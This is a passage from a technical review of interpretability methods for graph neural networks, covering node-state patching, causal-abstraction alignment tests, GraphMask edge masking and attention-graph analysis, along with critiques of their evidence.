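| Messages p2→p3 and p4→p3 exchanged | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| States of p2 and p4 exchanged | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 7 |

The shared receiver, p3, stays at 9 in both tests, but exchanging the states changes every other node. A readout that sums the nodes would not show this difference, since both runs total 39.

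When edges have weights, exchanging two nodes' states can change even the state of a receiver they share. In the four-node shortest-path graph, a = 2 and b = 5 after step 1, and their messages to t, with edge weights added, are 8 and 6. Exchanging these messages leaves t at 6, but exchanging the states changes the messages to 5 + 6 = 11 and 2 + 1 = 3, so t falls to 3.

In a star graph, identical edges join one centre node to several leaves. If later layers do not use the original node features again, swapping the states of two leaves cannot change a graph-level output, even if the states differ. The leaves have the same neighbour, so the swap only renumbers them for the rest of the run. An experimenter who saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the network does not use the leaves.

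### Ways to fix a matching

The simplest solution is to keep the graph and change only its node or edge features, as He and colleagues do. Each node is then its own counterpart. However, the two runs cannot differ in structure, which rules out the most direct test of tasks that depend on structure alone, such as finding the nodes whose removal would disconnect a graph.

If the graphs differ, the experimenter can match nodes by a marked role. A shortest-path task marks the source, so the source of one graph can be matched to the source of another. *LLM Enhancers for GNNs* (2025) does something similar in a small worked example that exchanges the class of one named neighbour. Matching by role is the closest counterpart to partial alignment in text, but it covers only nodes that have a role, and most nodes in a road map are neither source nor target. The experimenter can invent further roles,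 such as "two steps from the source", but these rely on a guess about what the network computes, and several nodes may share a role.

Nodes can also be matched by an external order when the data include one, such as the order of residues along a protein chain. The matching is only as good as the correspondence between positions in the two graphs, and a single insertion in one graph shifts the number of every later node.

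Canonical labelling computes a node order, numbering any two isomorphic graphs in the same way, up to their symmetries. It doesn't guarantee consistent numbering across non-isomorphic graphs, and adding one edge may renumber most of the nodes. The templates in *Autobahn* have the same limit, and the paper notes that most collections of graphs contain many non-isomorphic ones.

The experimenter can also average the effect over all admissible matchings instead of choosing one. In the table for node b above, the four effects average 0.625. This average does not depend on how the graphs are stored, but it mixes the sensible match with absurd ones, such as giving b the state of a node with no route. Restricting the average to nodes that share a role or feature helps. When every node is patched at once, two graphs of ten nodes have 3,628,800 complete matchings, so the experimenter can run only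 a sample.

The average has to be over outputs, not states. The mean of the four donor states is 250.75. Copying it into b raises t to 8, an effect of −0.5, because the large starting value of t dominates the mean.

An experimenter can avoid matching the nodes within a set by patching a quantity computed from the whole set, such as the pooled vector that a readout produces or the total of the messages reaching a node. Patching a master node connected to all the others also works, since every graph has exactly one. *Introducing Expertise Logic into Graph Representation Learning from A Causal Perspective* (2023) performs its interchange interventions at the projection head, a module that processes the GNN's representation, so it doesn't swap states between individual nodes. These tests don't show which nodes mattered. Patching the whole pooled vector is also uninformative if the prediction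 depends only on that vector, and the same is true of patching a node's final state when the prediction depends only on that state.

When scores are pooled after separate patches, positive and negative effects can cancel. Haklay and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small by ranking connections twice, once by summing signed scores over positions and once using absolute values throughout. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used one method on different subsets of the data. He and colleagues average signed scores over the nodes of a graph, so the same cancellation could occur there.

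### Graphs of different size or degree

If the base graph has more nodes than the donor, some base nodes have no counterpart. The experimenter can leave those nodes unpatched, which mixes information from both graphs in the patched run, or reuse some donor states. If the donor is larger, some of its node states go unused.

Haklay and colleagues face a similar problem in text when one prompt has "war" where another has "Black Plague". They label both as the subject and add up the scores of the tokens within each label, which makes results comparable across prompts of different lengths. Swapping states between those prompts would need a further rule, because the labels don't determine which of the two states from "Black Plague" should replace the one from "war".

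Differences in degree remain even when the matching is obvious. Take a star with three leaves as the base and a star with five leaves as the donor, and match centre to centre. In the adding network, with every node starting at 1, the base centre is 4 after layer 1 and the donor centre is 6. All leaves are 2 in both graphs, so it does not matter which leaf matches which. Patching in layer 2 then gives:

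| Value taken from the donor | Centre after layer 2 | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|
| None (base run) | 4 + 6 = 10 | 0 |
| The centre's own state | 6 + 6 = 12 | 1/3 |
| The total of messages reaching the centre | 4 + 10 = 14 | 2/3 |
| Both (equal to the donor run) | 6 + 10 = 16 | 1 |

The centre's patched layer 1 state reflects five leaves, but layer 2 still adds up messages from only three, so the centre's output is one that neither graph would give. The patch raises each leaf from 6 to 8, the donor's value, because a leaf has one neighbour in both graphs. Its effect is therefore 1 at the leaves and 1/3 at the centre.

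An experimenter who wants to replace the individual messages has five vectors to insert but only three places to put them. Patching the sum of the messages avoids this problem, but it no longer separates each leaf's contribution. In a graph convolutional network, the base graph's degrees also determine the weights applied to a patched state when it is passed to neighboring nodes.

### When order is part of the input

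A network can also read a graph as a sequence. *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* (Shin, Jeong and Han, 2026) studies a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that receives a graph as a list of node tokens and edge tokens. Inside the model, "the seventh token" therefore refers to a definite position. But the token in that position may represent a different node in another graph, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that shuffling the list leaves the answer unchanged.

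The study used activation patching and linear probes. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from the internal states, so they give only correlational evidence. The three tasks were finding a node's degree, deciding whether it lies on a ring, and predicting shortest-path distances.

The paper has two different public abstracts, one on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML and the other on LG AI Research's website. Neither is dated, so it is unclear which is later.

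The LG abstract and the ICML abstract of *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* are compatible on degree. Both place the information in the shallow layers, and the ICML abstract adds that the model uses it directly to give the answer. For distances, both report causal evidence that early layers work out local connections and pass them to a single attention head, but they disagree about what that head does. In the ICML abstract, it copies adjacency (which nodes are joined), and later layers refine a representation of distance. In the LG abstract, it does something like selecting a breadth-first search tree, which records how a search spreading from one node reaches all the others. The LG abstract's claim is stronger, since such a tree already contains much of the answer.

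The ring results differ more. According to the ICML abstract, the model gathers evidence about nodes that are not on rings and has no circuit for detecting cycles. This strategy can partly work using local information, because a node with only one neighbour cannot lie on a ring. The LG abstract reports only that a linear probe can decode ring membership at shallow layers and that the probe's accuracy in each layer tracks the causal contributions found by ablation.

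According to the LG abstract, attention heads that specialised weakly under a fixed node order developed distinct roles when training shuffled the order, making shuffling a key driver of specialisation. This effect is absent from the ICML abstract, so it is safer to treat it as unsettled.

Shuffling the tokens during training encourages a transformer to ignore their order but does not force it to. An experimenter can measure any remaining dependence on order by reordering the tokens of both graphs, updating the matching to fit, and repeating the patch. The effect must stay the same up to rounding in a message-passing network, but in a transformer of this kind it may change, and the change shows how much the result depends on token order.

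## Swapping node states in a network trained on a known rule

When the experimenter has written the rule that labels the graphs, the correct output after any swap is the label that the rule gives after the same change. *LLM Enhancers for GNNs*, by Hang Gao and colleagues, tests a GNN this way. A language model, Llama 3, turns the text attached to each node into a vector, and a GCN takes these vectors as its node features. The language model's weights stay fixed, so only the GCN learns the task.

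### The graphs and the rule

Gao and colleagues built their graphs from 5,660 Wikipedia entries in three classes (spaceflight, computers and software) and fifteen subclasses. Each entry supplies the text of a node. Shared subclasses and links between entries determine the edges.

For the node-level task they made up to 3,000 graphs with an average of 28.9 nodes. Each graph has one target node, $v$, which the network must put into one of three classes. The rule that gives the correct class has three stages:

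1. It groups the nodes by their distance from $v$ and finds the most common category at distances 1, 2 and 3. These are the variables Ψ₁, Ψ₂ and Ψ₃.
2. It combines the categories of nodes with those of their neighbours into two further variables, Φ₁ and Φ₂. Only Φ₂ takes in neighbours more than one step away.
3. It works out the class of $v$ from the results.

The paper describes the last two stages in words and gives no formulas for them.

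The graph-level task uses up to 1,500 graphs averaging 20.5 nodes, built from ten types of structure such as stars, grids and complete graphs. Its first-stage variables are substructures of 3, 6 and 9 nodes, and its second-stage variables describe the type of the whole structure.

### Comparing a swap in the rule with a swap in the network

The paper explains the method with a simpler rule, in which $v$ takes the most common class among its neighbours. Suppose $v$ has three neighbours, u₁, u₂ and u₃, with classes A, B and A in the base graph, so $v$ belongs to class A. In the donor graph they have classes B, A and B. The test of the variable "class of u₃" then runs as follows:

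1. In the rule, give u₃ its class from the donor graph. The neighbours are now A, B and B, so the rule's answer changes to B.
2. In the network, choose some hidden values and patch them from the donor run into the base run.
3. Measure how far the network's output is from the rule's answer, B.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of graphs and many choices of hidden values, and keep the choice with the smallest average mismatch.

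Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, call the first step an abstract swap and the second a neural swap. Write $r$ for the rule, $A$ for the variable being tested, $f$ for the network and $S$ for the chosen hidden values. The loss that Gao and colleagues minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|^2} \sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \sum_{G' \in \mathcal{G}} D\Big(r(G;\, A \leftarrow G'),\ f(G;\, S \leftarrow G')\Big)$$

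Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of graphs, $G$ is the base graph, $G'$ is the donor, and the arrow means "takes its value from". $D$ is the cross-entropy, and because the rule always puts probability 1 on a single class, it equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the rule's class after the swap. A loss of 0 means the network assigns that class probability 1 on every pair.

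The node is the smallest unit in the experiments, so a candidate $S$ consists of whole node states in one layer. The first candidate is random, but the paper does not explain how the search continues or how many candidates it covers, although a graph of 29 nodes has more than 500 million sets of nodes in each layer.

The paper also does not state how it matches nodes between the two graphs. The grouping by distance from $v$ suggests matching nodes at distance 1 in one graph to those at distance 1 in the other, but the two groups may differ in size. Readers can check the public code, but they could not repeat the swaps from the paper alone.

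The choice of graph pairs also matters. The next table shows three possible donors for the base graph above, with neighbours A, B and A.

| Donor's u₁, u₂, u₃ | Rule's answer after swapping u₃ | Donor's own label |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, B | B | B |
| C, C, B | B | C |
| B, B, A | A | B |

A neural swap that carried over the donor's whole answer, instead of only the class of u₃, would agree with the rule in the first row and disagree in the other two. To save computation, Gao and colleagues dropped pairs like the last one, where the swap doesn't change the rule's answer. This prevents a swap with no effect from scoring well. But it also removes the pairs where the network's answer should stay the same, and those are a good check against swapping too much.

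### Losses by layer

The standard GCN in these experiments has four layers and 256 numbers in each node state. Gao and colleagues adjusted the length of training and the difficulty of the task until every model was at least 90% accurate. They ran the node-level swaps on 500 test graphs, which were also among the training graphs. For each layer they report the lowest loss that the search found:

| Variable in the rule | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
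|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ₁ | 0.638 | 0.541 | 2.483 | 1.844 | 0.790 |
| Φ₂ | 0.060 | 0.058 | 1.520 | 0.089 | 1.113 |

A loss of 0.058 corresponds to a typical probability of 94% for the rule's answer, a close match. The best loss for Φ₁, 0.541, corresponds to only 58%. Assigning equal probability to the three classes would give a loss of about 1.10, and four of the ten entries are worse. This can happen when a swap has little effect and the network still gives its original answer a high probability.

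Gao and colleagues conclude that the best match lies in layers 0 and 1, with the first-stage variables slightly ahead of the second-stage ones. The table supports the first claim better than the second. For Φ₂, layers 0 and 1 differ by 0.002, and layer 3 is only 0.031 behind the best. For Φ₁, layers 0 and 1 differ by 0.097. The paper does not report how much these losses vary across repeated training runs, so it is unclear whether another run would put the same layer first.

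On the graph-level task, too, the substructures matched best at an earlier layer than the type of the whole structure did. The paper infers that variables closer to the raw input tend to be represented in shallower layers of the GCN. This is plausible for any network that computes in stages, but the evidence for this order is weak on the node-level task.

Swapping the final state of $v$ always copies in the donor's whole answer, and swapping any other final state does nothing. If layer 4 is the final layer, as the numbering suggests, its losses mostly measure how often the donor's label happens to match the rule's answer after the swap, so we can learn very little from them about what the network has computed.

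#### The pattern across depths

Gao and colleagues then trained GCNs of different depths and repeated the test for the first-stage variables of the node-level task. The match was consistently worse in even-numbered layers than in odd-numbered ones, and worst in the final layer. On the graph-level task, the best match stayed in the middle layers regardless of the size of the node states. The researchers take this to mean that the GCN keeps much the same logical structure as it grows.

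The second-stage variables in the table only partly follow the odd-even pattern. Layer 0 is almost as good as layer 1 for Φ₂, and layer 4 is much better than layer 3 for Φ₁. The way the network makes its prediction would produce a poor match in the final layer however many layers the network had. The alternation between odd and even layers is harder to explain, and it could come from the architecture or the graphs rather than anything the network learned.

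An untrained network would help settle this, but the paper does not include one as a control. It repeats the analysis with random node features and on OGBN-Arxiv, a graph of citations between papers, but these tests change only the data. An untrained GCN would probably be too weak a control, since its outputs bear no relation to the labels. A stronger control would leave the message-passing layers random and train only the final classifier. If the same pattern appeared there, learning in the message-passing layers could not be its cause.

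The paper also finds that models with lower losses tend to be more accurate, partly because of how the loss is defined. It compares the network's output with the rule's labels, and a network that often gets the label wrong without a swap will often get it wrong after one.

Finally, Gao and colleagues used their findings to redesign the connection between the language model and the GNN. The new module raised accuracy by 0.67 to 3.09 percentage points in 27 combinations of dataset, language model and GNN. This is useful in practice, but choosing better text features could improve accuracy whether or not the network's hidden states match the rule.

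### From a low loss to a mechanism

Gao and colleagues justify the search with a theorem about total effects. A variable's total effect is the expected change in the output when the variable moves from one value to another. Under the theorem, the chosen hidden values have the same total effects on the output as the variable in the rule if the loss reaches its minimum.

It makes two assumptions that the experiments do not meet. The network must label every graph correctly, but the trained models were only required to reach 90% accuracy. The values of the hidden states must also correspond one-to-one with those of the rule's variable. A node state has 256 numbers and a category variable has only a few possible values, so many different states have to correspond to the same category.

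A corollary removes the second assumption if the network and the rule agree exactly on every swap. That would require a loss of 0, and the lowest loss in the table is 0.058. The paper treats the distance from 0 as a measure of how closely the network matches the rule. This is reasonable, but the proof covers only exact agreement.

A more basic problem would remain even if the loss were 0. A network with four layers has five sets of node states, so layer 0 presumably holds the input features, before any messages have given nodes information about their neighbours. Φ₂ depends on neighbours several steps away, so the network cannot have computed it yet, but the loss for Φ₂ in layer 0 is just 0.060.

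This happens because one can change Φ₂ by swapping the input features of all the nodes that determine it, which amounts to editing the input graph. Any network that labels the edited graph correctly will match the rule's output, whatever it computes internally. The swapped inputs are causes of Φ₂, so they have the right total effect in every accurate network.

Layer 1 would therefore need to match the rule clearly better than layer 0 to show that the GCN has computed Φ₂ there. Matching the rule with far fewer nodes would also be evidence, since a network that has computed a variable may hold it in one place. But the loss at layer 1 is only 0.002 lower than at layer 0, and the paper does not report how many nodes the best sets contain.

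### Alignment through flexibility alone

A search can also succeed because it has so many options. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The methods they studied use an alignment map to convert a hidden state into new coordinates, then swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back. If the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task.

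The theorem has four other conditions, which the paper argues are mild:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. The hidden states identify both inputs, so the map can turn each swap into a state that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires.

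The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The first task was to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. A small network with random weights scored over 80% with a flexible non-linear map. Randomly initialised Pythia language models reached 100% on the name-completion task described earlier.

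In a trained network, rotations (a simple kind of linear map) aligned well with the early layers but much worse with the third. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps. Conclusions from losses by layer about where a network holds a variable can therefore depend on which maps the experimenter allows.

Gao and colleagues used no learned map, so the theorem does not apply to their search. Swapping whole node states is closest to the most restricted method that Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried, which selects individual neurons without transforming their values. That method generally gave the worst alignments, which counts in favour of the GNN study.

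The number of candidate sets is still a concern because the lowest of many losses will be low partly by luck, especially if it is measured on the same graphs that guided the search. Chang and colleagues avoid this by using one set of input pairs to find promising places in the network, a separate set to choose the details of the swap, and a third to test the final choice. They add that even a high score on the last set does not prove that the algorithm and the network match exactly. The GNN study mentions only one set of graphs for its swaps.

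#### Replies to the objection

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but not the conclusion that alignment is worthless. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They argue that any alignment still gives real control over the network, so the network can fairly be said to implement the algorithm in a minimal sense. They think a good explanation should do more, in particular predict what the system will do in new cases.

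Their example is a child who can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. A child who has learned the general algorithm should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. An alignment that works only on the cases used to find it would not support this prediction.

The experiments by Sutter and colleagues give some support to this reply. Their flexible map for the name-completion task failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the data used to fit it. Flexibility also had limits in practice, since one of the three algorithms on the same-or-different task stayed near 50% with every kind of map.

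For the GNN study, this suggests finding the best node set on some graphs and testing it on graphs used in neither training nor the search. An experimenter could easily do this by setting aside one or two of the fifteen Wikipedia subclasses until the final test.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that restricting the map to linear functions is not a complete answer either. A linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's hidden state, one that varies with a property of the input but does not affect the output in question, and another that affects the output but does not depend on that property. Swapping the property then appears to control the output. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to determine whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

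In a more realistic case, *Parasite Features* examined how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers and found a two-dimensional part of the hidden state that seemed to record whether to carry a one. Swapping along one of its two dimensions could, for instance, change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But removing this part lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at 99.1% on average. The part was sufficient to steer the answer but hardly necessary for addition, although the paper allows that other components may have made up for the loss.

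Gao and colleagues tested only whether swapping node states could produce the rule's answers. To test necessity, an experimenter would remove what those states contribute and check whether the GCN still labels the graphs correctly. Removing whole states would also remove information unrelated to the variable, and the experimenter would have to decide what to put in their place.

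## Replacing messages with a learned baseline: GraphMask

GraphMask replaces removed messages with a baseline learned in training. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) applies the method to language-processing networks that are now far out of date. The method is still worth studying because it is an early and detailed treatment of message replacement, and the paper tests it on a task with a known answer.

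GraphMask is meant to find which edges a trained GNN relies on, and in which layer. The direct approach is erasure search, which looks for the largest set of edges that can be deleted without changing the prediction. But large graphs have too many sets to test, and deleting edges one at a time is subject to the masking seen in the shortest-path example.

Deletion can also disturb a network for reasons unrelated to the information on the edge. A GNN trained on graphs where every node has many neighbours may become unstable when some nodes have only a few. An edge may then matter only because it keeps a total at its usual size. Suppose a node receives the messages 4, 5, 6 and 20, and the task depends only on the 20:

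| Treatment of the messages 4, 5 and 6 | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 35 | 8.75 |
| Deleted | 20 | 20 |
| Set to 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Set to 5 | 35 | 8.75 |

Only the last treatment leaves the node's total input unchanged. Here 5 is also the average of the three messages, but the learned baseline can be any value that preserves the network's output. The experimenter therefore doesn't have to choose between zero and an average, both of which distorted the shortest-path results.

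### Gates, baselines and a tolerance

GraphMask gives each message in each layer a gate $z$, which is 1 to keep the message and 0 to replace it:

$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(l)} = z_{uv}^{(l)}\, m_{uv}^{(l)} + \big(1 - z_{uv}^{(l)}\big)\, b^{(l)}$$

All messages in layer $l$ share the baseline vector $b^{(l)}$. Training adjusts the baselines and the gates but leaves the GNN's own weights unchanged.

A small neural network $g$ computes every gate:

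$$z_{uv}^{(l)} = g\big(h_u^{(l-1)},\, h_v^{(l-1)},\, m_{uv}^{(l)}\big)$$

The classifier that predicts each gate takes as input the sender's state, the receiver's state and the message, all from an unmodified run. It does not use later layers, the prediction or the correct answer. GraphMask then runs the GNN again with the gates applied, so replacing a message in one layer also changes the states and messages in later layers. If the prediction stays the same, Schlichtkrull and colleagues regard the replaced messages as superfluous.

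Training looks for the smallest number of messages that keeps the output nearly unchanged:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{g,\,b}\ \sum_{G}\Big[K(G) + \lambda\big(D(G) - \beta\big)\Big]$$

$K(G)$ is the number of messages kept in graph $G$, counted over all layers, and $D(G)$ measures how far the masked output is from the original one. The tolerance $\beta$ is the largest difference the experimenter will accept, and 0.03 worked well for every task in the paper. Some tolerance is necessary because a smooth function rarely gives exactly the same output after a change.

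The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for exceeding the tolerance. If the outputs differ by 0.05, the penalty is $\lambda \times 0.02$, and training raises $\lambda$ until opening more gates reduces the total loss. Once the difference is below 0.03, $\lambda$ falls and minimizing the count $K$ closes gates again.

The number of nonzero gates changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. GraphMask therefore makes each gate random during training, with some chance of being exactly 0, some chance of being exactly 1, and otherwise a value in between. These probabilities vary smoothly, so training can adjust them. An edge's score is the probability that its gate is not zero, because even a message multiplied by 0.01 can pass on information. In the experiments, the scores ended close to 0 or 1.

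### Counting colours on a star graph

The first experiment uses star graphs with 6 to 12 leaves, in which every edge has a colour. A query names two colours, and the network must predict whether the graph has more edges of the first colour than the second. A one-layer GNN with sum aggregation got every example right. It has to count the edges of both colours, so a correct explanation keeps all of those edges and no others.

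Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared six methods. GNNExplainer learns a separate mask for each graph, giving each edge a value between 0 and 1. Integrated gradients scales the messages up from zero to their full value and adds up the output's sensitivity along the way. The information bottleneck method replaces messages with random noise. These three methods give graded scores, so the researchers chose the cut-off for each that worked best on validation data. In the table, precision is the share of kept edges that are correct, recall is the share of correct edges that the method kept, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

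| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, trained separately on each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, trained across examples | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Almost all the edges that erasure search and GNNExplainer kept were correct, but both methods missed five-sixths of the correct edges. Suppose the task is to decide whether a star has more black edges than blue ones, and the star has four black edges, two blue ones and three of other colours. The answer is yes, and it stays yes if only one black edge is left, since 1 is more than 0. A search that minimises the number of edges therefore stops at one, which gives a precision of 100% but a recall of only one in six, because all six black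 and blue edges count as correct. If the answer is no, the search can delete every edge, since 0 is not more than 0.

The paper calls this hindsight bias. The search runs separately on each example and already has the output, so it finds the fewest edges that reproduce that output. A single black edge is enough to produce the answer, but the network reached it by counting all six. The version of GraphMask that trains separate gates for each example has the same fault, so the learned baseline does not prevent it.

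Training one gating function across many examples does fix the problem here, partly because of the architecture. Every node starts with the same state, an encoding of the two colours in the query, and a message depends only on that state and the colour of its edge. All the black edges in a star therefore carry identical messages and give the gating function identical inputs, so it cannot keep one black edge and drop the rest. If removed messages contribute nothing, dropping all the black edges would make every answer no, and dropping all the blue edges would give a false yes whenever the star has some black edges but not a majority. The gating function therefore has to keep both colours to work across examples.

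This makes the task unusually favourable to shared gates. In a larger network, two edges that do the same job usually carry different messages, and a shared function could learn to keep only one of them. The experiment also does not show that a learned baseline is better than zero. The stars vary in size, so the network must already handle different numbers of messages, which is why the paper accepts zero as the baseline for integrated gradients on this task.

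### Question answering, layer by layer

The first real network answers questions whose evidence is spread over several documents. Each node is a mention of an entity, such as a person or place. Edges join mentions that have the same wording, occur in the same document or refer to the same entity according to a coreference program. A fourth edge type, called complement, joins every pair of mentions that has no other edge. Three GNN layers pass messages over this graph, and the network then picks one entity as the answer.

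GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%. Removing a random quarter of the kept edges reduced accuracy to 55.2%, which means that many of them were necessary as well as jointly sufficient. Five training runs with different random seeds gave similar gates, with an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

No one knows which edges matter in a network like this, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed all the edges in one layer at a time and compared the drop in performance with the share of importance each method assigned to that layer.

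| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the layer's edges (59.0% with all edges) | 33.1% | 41.6% | 52.0% |
| Share of edges kept by GraphMask, trained across examples | 51.6% | 28.8% | 19.6% |
| Share of edges kept by GraphMask, trained per example | 0.4% | 8.6% | 91.0% |
| Share of GNNExplainer's total score | 4.3% | 11.9% | 83.8% |
| Share of integrated gradients' total score | 11.3% | 33.0% | 55.7% |

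Only GraphMask with shared gates ranks the layers in the same order as the damage does. GNNExplainer mostly kept edges in the top layer that pointed at the predicted answer. This is hindsight bias again, because those edges are enough to reproduce the answer once it is known. Integrated gradients understates the importance of distant information because a message from a lower layer has to pass through partly scaled messages above it.

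The check has a weakness because it drops a whole layer, which is the kind of deletion GraphMask was designed to avoid. The paper's figures suggest that this disrupts the network. When the researchers removed every edge that GraphMask had kept, in all three layers, accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 33.1% after dropping layer 0 alone. The first test removes more information but lowers accuracy less, so part of the drop in the second must come from disruption. The layer order may still be right, but the size of each drop is a poor measure of how much information the layer carries.

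Complement edges make up 73.5% of the graph, and GraphMask kept some of them in layer 0 but none in later layers. This suggests that the network first gathers general context and then passes messages along more specific links. The share of kept edges that lie on a path from a mention of the query's entity rises from 11.8% in layer 0 to 73.8% in layer 2.

The paths found by GraphMask connected the query to the chosen entity in 72.1% of cases and to the average candidate in 69.2%, so the network also seems to collect evidence about the alternatives. A method that keeps only what is needed to reproduce the final answer would miss this.

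### Semantic role labelling and the size of a gate

Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom in a sentence. The second system that Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied does this with a GNN that passes messages in both directions along the sentence's grammatical tree. One version also contains an LSTM, a network that reads words in order.

| | With LSTM | GNN only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages kept by GraphMask | 4% | 16% |
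| F1 of the original network | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| F1 with GraphMask's selection | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| F1 after removing a random quarter of that selection | 83.1 | 74.4 |

The version with the LSTM needs fewer messages, probably because the LSTM already carries information between words. In that version, 88% of the kept edges point to a word that the network assigns a role to.

This GNN has gates of its own, learned along with the task, each of which multiplies a message by a number between 0 and 1. This number turned out to be a poor measure of the message's importance. On development data the average gate was 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Dropping every message whose gate was more than one standard deviation below the average removed 42% of the edges and lowered F1 by 16.1 points. GraphMask removed 84% to 96% of the messages and lowered F1 by less than one point.

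So a message with a small gate can still be important. A gate of 0.05 on a message of 100 contributes 5, while a gate of 0.5 on a message of 2 contributes 1, and later layers may depend more on either contribution. The gates in this network seem to scale messages rather than select among them.

The comparison with GraphMask is not quite fair, because GraphMask chose different messages and also replaced them with a learned baseline, while the gate test dropped them. A cleaner test would replace the low-gate messages with the same baseline, which might remove some of the 16.1 points.

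### Attention as a map of information flow

Attention weights invite the same shortcut. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, combined the weights from all parts of a network into one table of how much each node attends to each other node. They averaged the attention heads within each layer and multiplied the resulting matrices across layers:

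$$A = A_2 A_1$$

If node $i$ gives node $j$ a weight of 0.5 in layer 2, and $j$ gives node $k$ a weight of 0.4 in layer 1, this route adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the entry for $i$ and $k$. The full entry is the sum of these products over all intermediate nodes.

El and colleagues applied this to seven node-classification datasets, using models with at most two layers and two heads. Some models could attend to any node but had a bias towards nearby ones, and others had no such bias. They turned each attention table into a graph by keeping about as many of the largest entries as the original graph had edges. These graphs matched the real edges with an F1 between 28% and 86% for the biased models, and always below 4% for the unbiased ones.

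The second result is less surprising given that the paper's update rule for the unbiased model contains no edges. The model could recover the graph only from whatever information the node features carry about it.

In the unbiased models, a few nodes received high attention from all the others. El and colleagues call these reference nodes and hypothesize that the network classifies each node by comparing it with them. They also report that, on some datasets, the biased and unbiased models can reach similar accuracy with very different attention patterns, and conclude that the models use different algorithms.

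An attention weight is only part of a message, since the network multiplies it by a vector computed from the sender's state. A reference node might send a vector close to zero, or one that later layers don't use. Attention weights must also sum to one, so the network has to assign weight to a node's incoming messages even when none of them is useful. In any of these cases, the table would look the same as if the reference nodes determined the classification.

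The multiplication omits another route too. Each layer adds a node's previous state to what it receives. Including this in a simplified linear version, where $I$ stands for a node keeping its own state, gives

$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1$$

An Attention Graph contains only the last of these four terms. El and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that matrix multiplication may miss nonlinear interactions between layers. They add that averaging over heads may oversimplify.

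To test the hypothesis about reference nodes, an experimenter could replace their messages with a baseline, do the same for an equal number of randomly chosen nodes, and compare how many other nodes change class in each case. Activation patching could then show what the reference nodes contribute. Each dataset is a single graph, so the donor run could use the same graph with the reference node's features altered, and each node would be matched to itself across the two runs. If the other nodes' classes changed to match those in the donor run, this would support the comparison hypothesis. If nothing changed, high attention would not reliably indicate what the network uses.

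Training can bring attention closer to causal influence. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) studied GNNs that control teams of three to five simulated robots. A penalty added during training encouraged each robot to concentrate its attention on a few others. By the paper's main measure, GNNExplainer identified the influential links best without the penalty, while the attention weights did best with it. The robots performed their tasks about as well with the penalty as without it. This result is for networks with a single attention layer, where the weights do not have to account for routes through several layers.

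### Later tests of GraphMask and of shared masks

Kailas and colleagues also tested GraphMask, and it tended to score worst. Their main measure is the change in output from removing the explanation minus the change from keeping only the explanation. They attribute the low scores to GraphMask's all-or-nothing choices, which cannot represent one robot influencing another slightly. But they scored the methods by changing the table of links between robots, without replacing the missing messages with a learned baseline. GraphMask's selection is only meant to be sufficient when the baseline replaces those messages.

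Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) judged GraphMask more harshly in a larger benchmark, *Measuring What Matters*, which compared eight methods on ten tasks. They removed edges in order of importance and counted how often this changed the output faster than removing them in random order. GraphMask scored between 0.31 and 0.48, against a nominal chance level of 0.5, and they concluded that it "consistently underperforms and should be avoided".

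Several features of the benchmark count against GraphMask:

- The scoring counts ties with the random order as failures, which can push a score below 0.5 even if the ranking is no worse than random.
- GraphMask's scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so they say little about which of two kept edges should come first.
- The benchmark deletes edges outright. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) shows with GNNExplainer that masking edges in the graph and masking messages can give different results.

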